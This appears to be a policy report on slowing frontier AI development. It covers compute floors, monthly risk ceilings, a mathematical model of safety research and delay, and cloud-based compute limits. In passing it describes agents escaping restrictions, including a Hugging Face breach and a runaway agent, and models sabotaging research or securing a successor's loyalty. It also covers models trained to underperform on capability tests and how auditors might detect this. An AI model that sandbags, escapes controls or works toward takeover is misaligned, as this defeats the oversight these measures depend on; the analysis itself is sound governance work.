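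Insurers have considered catastrophe bonds worth up to $1 billion for AI data centres. Singh reports in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds to cover AI data centre risks* that these would mainly cover earthquakes and hurricanes, so they would insure the buildings against disasters, not the public against harm from the AI models. Existing cyber catastrophe bonds are more relevant, since an AI system could carry out a cyberattack that they cover. The investment manager Man Group thinks they can withstand the disruption from Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Willard (2026) in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*.

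Investors may be slow to accept a new kind of risk. In Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026), a lawyer who works on these bonds says issuers are combining familiar risks rather than adding new ones. Artemis reports that the first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States appeared only in 2026, and that the same $67.5 million also has to cover storms.

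## Compute shares and monthly risk caps proposed by the AI Futures Project

A regulator could also limit a developer's dangerous work directly, however much money the developer has set aside. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four ways for the US government to do so. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Two of the four proposals adjust the limits according to a measurement, though not a count of errors. One uses how capable the best models are, and the other uses how much risk outside assessors think each company is creating.

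### Calls to slow down

The proposal responded to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

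In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed that developers pause together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, whereas the letter named no trigger. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a think-tank report on the letter, found evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far it would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. The report still supported some preparation.

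In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that misbehaved in the same way could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make models more reliably do what people intend. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then with authoritarian ones.

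Slowing AI development could delay medical cures, as Amodei acknowledges. He expects AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Some critics suspected that his call for a slowdown was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Others think a slowdown is too weak, since it would only postpone disaster if superintelligent AI can never be made safe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban such AI permanently.

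### The four options

| Option | Limit | What would change the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute in use must serve outside customers | The government replaces it with another option |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Measured capability |
| Nine-month lag | Developers may use a model for AI research only nine months after its training ends | A government decision |
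| Risk ceiling | Each company may create about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | New evidence, including what China does |

The AI Futures Project would start with the pause because it needs the least preparation. Developers could keep selling access to existing models, but any chips that customers didn't need would stand idle. The pause would also cover internal models. It would be incomplete, since developers could stockpile training data beforehand and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The government would then move to either the floors or the lag, and to the risk ceiling once it had competent assessors.

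Under the compute floors, a developer with 100,000 accelerators would reserve 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for safety research. That would leave 5,000 for all work on making models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI research agents. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5,000 accelerators would. Because the floors are percentages, a developer that doubled its accelerators could also use twice as many for capabilities.

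The nine-month lag restricts which models do the research. It delays when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would also probably have access to each model before the developer used it for research, which gives people time to notice problems. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models behaved well. The commenter also pointed out that the end of training is hard to define. A developer that kept making small changes to a model might restart the nine months each time, or it might claim that the changes didn't count.

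Anthropic later adopted a delay much shorter than nine months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones. Amodei suggested a delay of 60 to 90 days for a possible law.

The AI Futures Project would start strict limits at roughly the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile, but all favour trying moderate ones now, such as a minimum share of 5 to 20 per cent for safety research.

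### How measured capability would move the floors

The government would measure the capability of the best models, including internal ones, and adjust the floors accordingly. The AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, perhaps with more emphasis on risky abilities such as automating AI research. The project doesn't specify how fast the score may rise or how much the floors should move in response.

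The adjustments would have to be small. In a hypothetical example, the government wants the score to rise by no more than 5 points a year but measures a rise of 8. If it increased the customer floor from 70 to 72 per cent, the compute left for capabilities would fall from 5 to 3 per cent of the total, a cut of two-fifths. The developer's own incident record would not affect the cut. Because the floors would apply equally to all frontier developers, one company's breakthrough could reduce its rivals' research compute.

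Developers would have a reason to make their models look weaker than they are. A company could train a model to do badly on AI research tests while keeping its full ability for internal use. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model briefly on AI research tasks, since its scores should jump if the ability were only hidden. AI auditors could also read the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform, and private benchmarks would be harder to prepare for. Every check except the private benchmarks requires deep access to the company, so the capability measurements would depend on the same auditors as the compute floors.

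### What auditors would have to check

Small labelling errors matter because capability research would get only 5 per cent of a developer's compute. If the developer recorded another 1 per cent as customer service but used it for capability research, the compute for that research would rise by a fifth. Genuine customer service can also hide research. For instance, an outside firm could pay to run a model, use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the developer. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. It thinks whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough to enforce the floors, but prefers auditors with the same access as a privileged employee.

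Anthropic began providing such access in October 2026. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The employees may publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what the company may not be able to publish. Under a compute floor, outsiders might therefore see the auditors' conclusions but not the figures behind them.

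Six people are very few for this work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and calls the arrangement a pilot. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argued that by early December developers were still not giving evaluators everything that employee-like access implies, partly to protect their intellectual property.

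Another problem is that METR has access only by the company's invitation. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that a company could welcome auditors while their findings were harmless and restrict them once an audit threatened its training. Auditors who enforce compute floors would need a legal right to enter, as bank examiners have, because their findings could do the company far more harm than embarrassment.

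The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require developers to slow down with little preparation. One reader replied that no existing statute mentions compute allocation or capability caps, and estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years. Another answered that Congress can pass emergency laws within days. Fortune (2026) reports that the government did restrain developers in 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But stopping a release is much simpler than supervising how a company divides its chips, so these cases are weak evidence that the government could impose the floors quickly.

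The AI Futures Project considers auditors and government enforcement sufficient for a purely American rule. It sees hardware checks, such as devices that monitor data-centre networks, mainly as preparation for an international agreement.

### Why the safety research would be public

Auditors could count the chips set aside for safety research, but they would struggle to tell whether the research was about safety. The developer understands its research better than any regulator does, and much of that research probably serves both safety and commercial goals. For example, work on making a model follow instructions may also make it a better product.

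Publishing the results of safety research removes the need to distinguish it from capabilities research. A developer that used its safety allocation to improve capabilities would pay for all the compute and then share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Outsiders could also spot flagrant cheating. Developers could also meet the minimum safety share by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

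However, a developer might keep its newest models and methods out of the research so that rivals couldn't copy them. The research would then be easy to check but less relevant to the most dangerous systems. The AI Futures Project would start with a floor of 5 per cent, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities. Results and code would be public by default, except for code that revealed something like a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions, but the auditors would ensure that any progress on capabilities was published. The government would raise the floor towards 25 per cent only once the arrangement seemed to produce safety research without too much progress on capabilities.

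### What 1 per cent a month adds up to

The fourth option is a risk ceiling, which caps the hazard a company may create. The hazard is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month, assuming none has happened yet. Several outside assessors would have employee-level access to each company and estimate its hazard over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

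The AI Futures Project illustrates the ceiling with the period between Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its example, this period lasts 1.5 years at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the ceiling, the total risk falls to around 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group calculates that, for three frontier companies, this means an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month.

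If h is each company's monthly hazard and the companies' risks are independent, the total risk is:

1 − (1 − h)^(companies × months)

Over 17 months: 1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

Over 30 months: 1 − 0.99^(3 × 30) ≈ 0.60

The figure of 1 per cent therefore matches the 40 per cent target only if the dangerous period lasts about 17 months. That is slightly shorter than it would be at full speed, but a slowdown is meant to lengthen it. If the ceiling lengthened the period by a year, the total risk would be about 60 per cent, which is below 75 per cent but well above the target.

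| Monthly ceiling for each of three companies | Total risk after 17 months | Total risk after 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23% | 36% |
| 1% | 40% | 60% |
| 2% | 64% | 84% |

To keep the total risk at 40 per cent over 30 months, each company's monthly risk would have to average about 0.57 per cent. The AI Futures Project would allow a higher maximum in the riskiest months because the early months might be safer, but the average would still have to fall.

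Total risk also depends on the number of companies. Five companies, each with a 1 per cent risk a month, would create a total risk of about 57 per cent over 17 months, so the government would have to lower every company's ceiling when a new one reached the frontier. The total would be somewhat lower if the companies' models shared faults, because their risks would then overlap.

The AI Futures Project calls the risk allowed by even its original target "enormously high". It compares this risk with the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. A 1 per cent risk spread over the 730 hours in a month is about one in 73,000 per hour. The group chose its figure as an example of what the United States might achieve alone, and expects that even this could be very hard to meet.

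Assessors would also need to agree on which step of an AI takeover their estimates covered, because two assessors who chose different steps could report very different percentages for the same company. A takeover could have many steps, from a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre to the death of more than a billion people. The early steps are more useful for regulation because a government could still respond, but they are harder to define.

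### What incidents could add to the estimate

The AI Futures Project wants developers to share details of safety incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, so counted errors could affect the risk estimate indirectly. One way to use them would be to split the hazard in two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents escape their restrictions twice a month and each escape has a 1 in 400 chance of becoming a catastrophe:

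2 × 1/400 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent a month

If the company reduced the escapes to one a month, its hazard would halve. But if a more capable model made each escape four times as dangerous, the same rate of two escapes a month would produce a hazard of 2 per cent, twice the ceiling. This is also why Amodei takes the Hugging Face breach so seriously although nobody was hurt.

A company can get the first number from incidents, provided it detects them, but not the second, which depends on what the model could do and whether anyone could stop it. A single incident can still correct an assessor's assumptions. For example, OpenAI was slow to respond to its runaway agent in September, so anyone who had expected a quick stop should have raised their estimate.

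Assessors also cannot rely on the absence of a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 300 company-months without one to show that the monthly hazard was below 1 per cent, which would take three companies more than eight years. If they had underestimated the hazard, a catastrophe might be the first clear evidence of the error.

### Compute floors compared with a risk ceiling

The AI Futures Project prefers a well-run risk ceiling to fixed compute floors. It projects that most of the extra time gained from floors would come while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models can help with safety research. It has the same objection to the nine-month lag, although the lag slows progress at high capability more than the floors do.

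A ceiling also rewards precautions other than going slowly. If a company caught a model trying to secure its successor's loyalty, withdrawing the model would reduce the company's assessed risk. Under the floors, the company could keep using the model as long as the chips were in the right categories. Developers might also choose less efficient designs whose reasoning people can read, or agree to adopt safer methods together, because this would give each of them more room below its ceiling.

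However, the compute floors are harder to manipulate than the risk caps. Suppose three equally weighted assessors estimate a company's hazard at 0.4, 0.8 and 2.4 per cent. The average is 1.2 per cent, so the company must reduce its risk. If the government replaced the most pessimistic assessor with one who estimated 0.6 per cent, the average would fall to 0.6 per cent and the company would pass. A government could do the reverse to punish a company it disliked. Using the same weights for every company doesn't prevent this, because officials still choose the assessors. A bribed official could also ignore a breach of the compute floors, but this would be much easier to prove than bias in a risk estimate, because records would show that the company had used its chips for the wrong purpose.

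Companies would also put pressure on the assessors. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a badly run cap could displace rules that are harder to game. Thezvi worries similarly about the risk reports that Amodei wants to make compulsory, and accuses Anthropic of already writing one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. METR's existing risk report on frontier developers contains no numerical estimates, so assessors would have to start producing figures they have so far avoided.

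A monthly risk ceiling also gives companies little reason to fund safety research whose benefits would come years later, and it may not account for the risk that somebody steals a model and builds on it elsewhere. A compute floor for published safety research would help with the lack of long-term research. The compute floors and the risk ceiling could therefore work together, with the floors as a fallback when assessors disagree or come under political pressure.

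### Whether China would catch up

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that limits on American companies would give China control of the technology, and argued that the more dangerous AI is, the more important it is for the West to develop it first.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Slowing the United States would therefore slow China as well. If China came close anyway, the United States could speed up again.

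American companies' security is also too weak to keep out a determined foreign government. If the companies race to build superhuman AI, China may steal it. Companies that slowed down while improving their security could end up with a larger lead at the stage that matters most.

The argument depends heavily on these estimates, which are the group's own. If China needed only four months to catch up, the United States would have a third of the time. Speeding up again would also be dangerous, since American companies might have to rush through the stage at which the AI Futures Project most wants them to slow down.

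Amodei takes a middle position, combining a slowdown with measures to preserve the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. These measures could buy time, but they may make cooperation harder. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The American and Chinese governments have nevertheless taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

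If the United States can delay by only about a year, the timing of that delay matters. Compute floors would use up much of the year while models were still relatively weak. That may be sensible while developers' security is poor, because China would have less to steal. Once security improves, a lag or a risk ceiling would save more of the delay for the models that are hardest to control.

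## An economic model of risk ceilings and delay limits

The AI Futures Project would cap the risk that each company may create in a month, but it estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped. A regulator that followed its plan would have to promise both that danger will stay below a set level and that development will not fall too far behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when a regulator can keep both promises.

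How long a developer must delay to stay under the risk ceiling depends mostly on how much a month of safety research reduces risk. If the research is productive, a short delay may be enough, but otherwise it could take years. Nobody has measured how productive the research is, and the regulator has to write the rule before finding out.

### Compute, capability, safety knowledge and hazard

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the same period as the AI Futures Project's example, from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts. Time t is in months, and capability F rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end.

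The first equation describes compute:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(Gt)

Compute starts at K₀ and grows at rate G, doubling every six months in the scenario. The developer gives a share i to customers, x to capability research and s to safety research, and the shares add up to 1. Without regulation, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 per cent, which Gan calls "full speed".

Capability rises at this rate:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

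Here xK is the compute used for capability research. The exponent ε is 0.5, so quadrupling this compute doubles the speed of research. The factor φ(F) is how productive an AI model of capability F is as a researcher. It grows tenfold over the period because better models speed up the work on their successors.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = a × 0.086 × y(s)

The unknown in this equation is a, the productivity of safety research. A value of 1 fits the forecasts behind the scenario. The multiplier y(s) equals 1 when safety research gets its usual 5 per cent of compute. It rises to only 2.74 when safety research gets all the compute, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns.

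The last equation gives the hazard, λ:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of running a model of capability F. The term k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them.

Slowing down prolongs exposure to the hazard of running the current models, but doesn't by itself reduce the step hazard of the next advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running the current models carries a hazard of 0.01 a month and the next advance adds 0.02 however long it takes. If the developer makes the advance in two months, the total is 0.04. If it takes four months, the total is 0.06. Delay therefore helps only if the developer learns enough in the extra time to offset the added hazard. A pause removes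 the step hazard while it lasts, but the hazard from the existing models continues because they keep running.

The hazard summed over the whole period is H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan counts only the hazard before F reaches 1, as the AI Futures Project does in its example.

### How the ceiling steers development

Below the ceiling, the developer works at its usual pace. Once the hazard reaches the ceiling, c, it may advance only as fast as the ceiling allows. Setting λ equal to c in the last equation and solving for the pace gives:

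dF/dt = [c × e^S − h(F)] / k(F)

The permitted pace rises as safety knowledge grows, which increases e^S, and falls as the models become more dangerous to run, which increases h(F). The compute freed by the slowdown goes to safety research, while customers' share of compute stays the same. That research helps produce the knowledge that will relax the restriction.

This is a graduated release rule without steps. Its indicator is an assessed risk, and the compute for capability research changes continuously with it.

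The rule fails if running the current model is already too dangerous. The formula then gives a negative pace, but the slowest possible pace is zero, so even a complete halt leaves the hazard above the ceiling. A real developer could withdraw the model, but capability never falls in Gan's equations, so there the developer can only wait for safety research to catch up.

### Whether a regulator can keep both promises

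The scenario reuses the AI Futures Project's figures, with three companies and a timeline of 18 months at full speed. The chance of catastrophe in those figures is 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent with a ceiling. The scenario allows 12 months of delay.

Gan treats the fall from 75 to 40 per cent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, then calculates how productive safety research would have to be to cause it. Each month of research at the usual 5 per cent of compute would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. This fitted productivity is a forecast expressed in different units, so it provides no new evidence about safety research.

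The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. Gan chose it so that the feedback rule uses exactly 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity.

Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82 a month, catastrophe would become more likely than not in about a week.) The conflict between the two promises follows from a few lines of arithmetic:

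- 2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57, so safety knowledge must cut the hazard by a factor of 57.
- ln(57) ≈ 4.05, and 4.05 / 0.69 ≈ 5.8, so it must halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
- 0.086 × 2.74 ≈ 0.236, the most knowledge a month can add at the fitted productivity, so each halving takes at least 2.9 months.
- 4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

The developer has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. This is enough time if safety research is as productive as the fitted value, but not if its productivity is less than 17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57 times that value.

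If productivity is below 0.57 times its fitted value, no combination of pauses, shares and caps can meet both the risk ceiling and the delay limit. At half the fitted value, for example, the developer would need at least 34.4 months, so the delay would be over 16 months. To limit the delay to 12 months, a regulator would have to raise the risk ceiling to about 0.082 a month, or 2.7 per cent per company.

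Reaching 0.57 doesn't guarantee success either. The calculation assumes safety research gets all the compute for the full 30 months, which would leave none for customers or for building the final model.

Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and reports checking all its output. The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic above, which is easy to check by hand.

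### Learn, then replay

One schedule comes close to the theoretical minimum. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and capability stays constant. Capability then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, but a year later.

Growing compute makes this possible. The developer has four times as much compute after a year, so an eighth of it does the research that half of it would have done before:

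0.50 / 4 = 0.125

The other seven-eighths of the compute can go to safety research during the remaining 18 months. If compute had not grown, repeating the original path would take half of it.

With this schedule, the developer can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. The requirement is higher than 0.57 mainly because the developer is still advancing when it reaches the final model. At that point the step hazard is as large as the state hazard, so the developer needs one more halving. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan cannot show whether any schedule works.

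At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, from 75 per cent at full speed in the fitted scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. The five-year loss is fairly small because compute and model quality grow so fast that most of the value comes after month 30, when normal service resumes.

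Measuring the productivity of safety research is valuable because better evidence could let a regulator make the same promise while customers give up less. If the regulator could rule out a productivity below 1, the schedule of this kind with the smallest loss would have 7.5 months of learning. During the replay, 21 per cent of compute would go to capability research, 40 per cent to safety and 39 per cent to customers. The five-year loss would be 4.1 per cent, again with an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe.

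Under the strict schedule, a developer would earn nothing from customers for 30 months, yet Gan assumes that its compute keeps doubling every six months. Investors or a government would have to pay for the chips.

It also depends on early safety research remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete by the end of the period, the required productivity rises from 0.69 to 1.07, so the fitted value is no longer enough. This is a serious weakness, because a method for finding deception in today's models might not work on much more capable ones.

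### When to use the delay

The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for the later stages. In Gan's baseline, though, a 12-month pause at the very start, with research compute moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later start reduces it further.

Waiting at the start adds little risk because the first models are relatively safe, and what the developer learns reduces the risk for the rest of the period. At full speed, three-quarters of the risk falls in the last three months. A pause that late means running dangerous models for longer, and less risk remains for it to reduce.

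The AI Futures Project's view has more support if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to start the pause is then just after month nine, which leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly better than the 30 per cent from pausing immediately. If only one condition holds, waiting barely lowers the risk.

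These results don't settle the dispute, because nobody knows how quickly safety knowledge goes out of date. They do show that the greater danger of late mistakes isn't enough on its own to justify a late pause.

### The ceiling compared with fixed compute shares

Gan also simulates compute floors similar to the AI Futures Project's. Safety research gets 25 per cent of compute, capability research 7.7 per cent and customers the rest. At the fitted productivity, these floors and the ceiling each delay the end of the period by 12 months. The table shows what happens when safety research is weaker than expected. In each row, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent.

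| Productivity of safety research | Risk with floors | Maximum delay with floors | Risk with ceiling | Maximum delay with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 16% | 12 months | 64.5% | 12 months |
| Half | 40% | 12 months | 82% | 25 months |
| A quarter | 60% | 12 months | 95% | 52 months |

Fixed shares produce the same dates however well safety research goes, so the only effect of disappointing research is more risk. A ceiling limits the hazard in any one month, so disappointing research causes delay, and the extra months at the ceiling add to total risk. At half the fitted productivity, the ceiling is worse than full speed.

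That comparison depends on holding the full-speed risk at 75 per cent. If the models' underlying danger is held constant instead, weaker safety research also raises the full-speed risk. When safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, the risk is 94 per cent at full speed and 88 per cent with the ceiling, despite a delay of almost 33 months.

The ceiling does poorly even at the fitted productivity because it restricts nothing until the hazard reaches the limit, just after month 13. The developer then spends almost 17 months at that limit:

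H ≈ 0.204 before the limit + 16.9 × 0.0492 ≈ 1.035

1 − e^(−1.035) ≈ 64.5%

A developer that spent all 30 months at the ceiling would create a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe without breaking the rule. Gan suggests a budget for cumulative hazard instead, which would limit total risk directly but conflict with the deadline in the same way.

The ceiling itself is not necessarily the problem. The strict learn-then-replay schedule stays within the same ceiling with the same delay, and at the fitted productivity it leaves a risk of only 2 per cent because it puts safety research first. It is a fixed compute plan that doesn't respond to the measured hazard. In this model, then, the most effective way to stay within the ceiling is to act long before the indicator reaches it.

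Fixed shares can also do harm. If safety research produced nothing, the floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the developer would spend longer running dangerous models.

Some safety research need not delay development. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a scenario that takes the extra compute for this research only from customers and uses more of it early. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. Gan describes these results as a conditional scenario built from judgments of risk, and the same caveat applies to the figures for the ceiling.

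### If assessors report half the true hazard

All the figures for the ceiling assume that assessors can observe the hazard, which Gan acknowledges is an idealisation. If assessors reported half of the hazard's true value, a developer that appeared to be at the ceiling of 0.0492 would have a real hazard of 0.0984.

The promise now looks easier to keep. The developer seems to need one halving fewer, or about 4.8 instead of 5.8:

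ln(2.82 / 0.0984) ≈ 3.36

3.36 / 0.236 ≈ 14.2 months

14.2 / 30 ≈ 0.47

A regulator would conclude that both promises might be kept even if safety research were only 0.47 times as productive as the fitted value, but the true minimum is 0.57.

The effect on the feedback rule is worse. Gan doesn't calculate this case, but solving the same equations with the true limit at 0.0984 gives the last column below.

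| | Full speed | Ceiling with accurate reports | Ceiling with half the hazard reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development begins to slow | Never | Month 13.1 | Month 14.9 |
| Period ends | Month 18 | Month 30 | About month 27 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 64.5% | About 78% |

The misread ceiling is slightly more dangerous than having no ceiling. With no ceiling, the developer moves at full speed and passes through the most dangerous period in about three months. With the misread ceiling, it spends about 12 months at a hazard of almost 0.1 a month. The regulator would see a developer that never exceeded the limit and finished three months early.

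This comparison assumes the danger ends when the period does. If the final models remain dangerous, the safety knowledge gained during the slowdown remains useful afterwards, while a developer that rushed to the end has little protection. When Gan lets the state hazard continue and resets the ceiling to match, an accurately measured ceiling lowers the risk by 52 percentage points instead of about 10.

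Wrong reports wouldn't affect a developer already following a fixed learn-then-replay schedule, because they don't alter its plan, but they could still mislead the regulator when it chooses the plan. If the reports showed half the true hazard, a year of learning would appear to work at a productivity of 0.59, although it needs 0.69. At 0.59, the chance of catastrophe would be roughly 13 per cent instead of 8. That would be a real harm, but much smaller than the harm from a feedback rule that depends on a faulty reading every month.

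Overestimating the hazard causes delay. If assessors reported twice the true hazard, the developer would seem to need at least 20 months of learning at the fitted productivity, and the regulator might reject an achievable ceiling.

Forecasters currently disagree by much more than a factor of two. The AI Futures Project's 75 per cent corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. Gan also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent (a total hazard of 0.29), and surveys in which AI researchers gave medians of 5 to 10 per cent (0.05 to 0.11). The forecasts cover different periods and events, but the highest total hazard is about 27 times the lowest.

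Incident counts could produce the same kind of error. If assessors estimated the hazard from how often agents escape their restrictions, a monitor that missed half the escapes would halve the estimate.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody yet knows whether the technology is good or bad for society, whereas Gan assumes that the danger is known but the value of safety research is not.

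A firm can learn about the technology by scaling it up (learning by doing), and everybody can learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up risks spreading something harmful that nobody can take back, while waiting postpones the benefits.

The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a maximum scale for the technology and revises it as evidence arrives. At each date, the maximum is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly, given what it knows then. The firm pays nothing at or below the maximum and cannot pay to exceed it.

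Koh and Sanguanmoo make four main assumptions:

- the technology is either good or bad, with benefits or harms that grow with its scale;
- the firm can scale it up but never back down;
- the firm knows at least as much as the regulator;
- the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

Under these assumptions, no other rule has a better worst case across everything the firm might know and however much it might like risk. The first half of the argument sets an upper limit on what any rule can achieve in the worst case. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can beat the regulator's own best plan.

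The second half shows that the speed limit never does worse than that plan. A firm that goes up to the limit follows the plan exactly. If the firm stops short, it must have bad news or expect to learn something by waiting. For example, society might gain 10 from a good technology and lose 10 from a bad one, while the firm would gain 10 or lose 4. Society would want to stop if the chance of a good outcome fell below 50 per cent, but the firm would carry on until it fell below about 29 per cent, so whenever this firm holds back, society would want it to.

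A tax gives a weaker guarantee, because a sufficiently risk-seeking firm will exceed the limit if it can pay to do so, much as a rich developer could under the collateral formula. A charge that applies below the limit might lead the firm to stop early to avoid it, even when the technology is beneficial.

Some rules that subsidise firms for moving up to the limit give the same worst-case guarantee. But the regulator would later want to abandon them, because without the subsidy a firm with bad news would be more willing to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee and that the regulator would always have reason to keep. This matters for AI because a developer that expected the regulator to abandon a rule would have less reason to obey it.

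The result still holds if waiting gives researchers time to make a bad technology safe, a case closer to Gan's problem. Learn-then-replay is a kind of speed limit, set at zero for the first year. Unlike a speed limit alone, it also specifies how the developer should use the spare compute.

The guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm, but not mistakes by the regulator. If assessors estimated the hazard at half its true level, the regulator would set the limit too high and the firm would use all of it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open what the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

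The economic model assumes that a firm can never scale back. This assumption fits an AI model that the developer has published or somebody has stolen. It fits less well when the developer controls every copy, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew its long-running model. Because scale never falls in the economic model, the limit never falls either. Bad news can stop the limit from rising, but it cannot make the firm reduce what it is already doing. The theorem therefore supports making a developer wait for more compute until the evidence improves, but it doesn't address whether to take compute back after an incident.

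## Chip licences and cloud limits on compute

A regulator that decided to take compute back from a developer after an incident could order the cloud companies that rent chips to the developer to supply fewer of them. Cloud companies can already limit a customer's use. The regulator might one day also be able to act through the chips themselves, by issuing expiring licences that a chip needs in order to run large computations, but such licences are still designs and early prototypes.

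### Limits through the cloud

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies help enforce AI rules, much as banks help stop money laundering. The companies would check the identity of their largest customers, record what they use and restrict those who break the rules. They already control access to their machines and measure use for billing, so they can estimate how much compute a large job uses without reading the customer's code. A provider could suspend an account, slow it down or give it fewer chips during an investigation.

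Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for a cloud provider to limit an account's compute. In 2024, a provider could not limit the compute for a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A cloud limit therefore caps the account's total compute and leaves the developer to choose what to give up.

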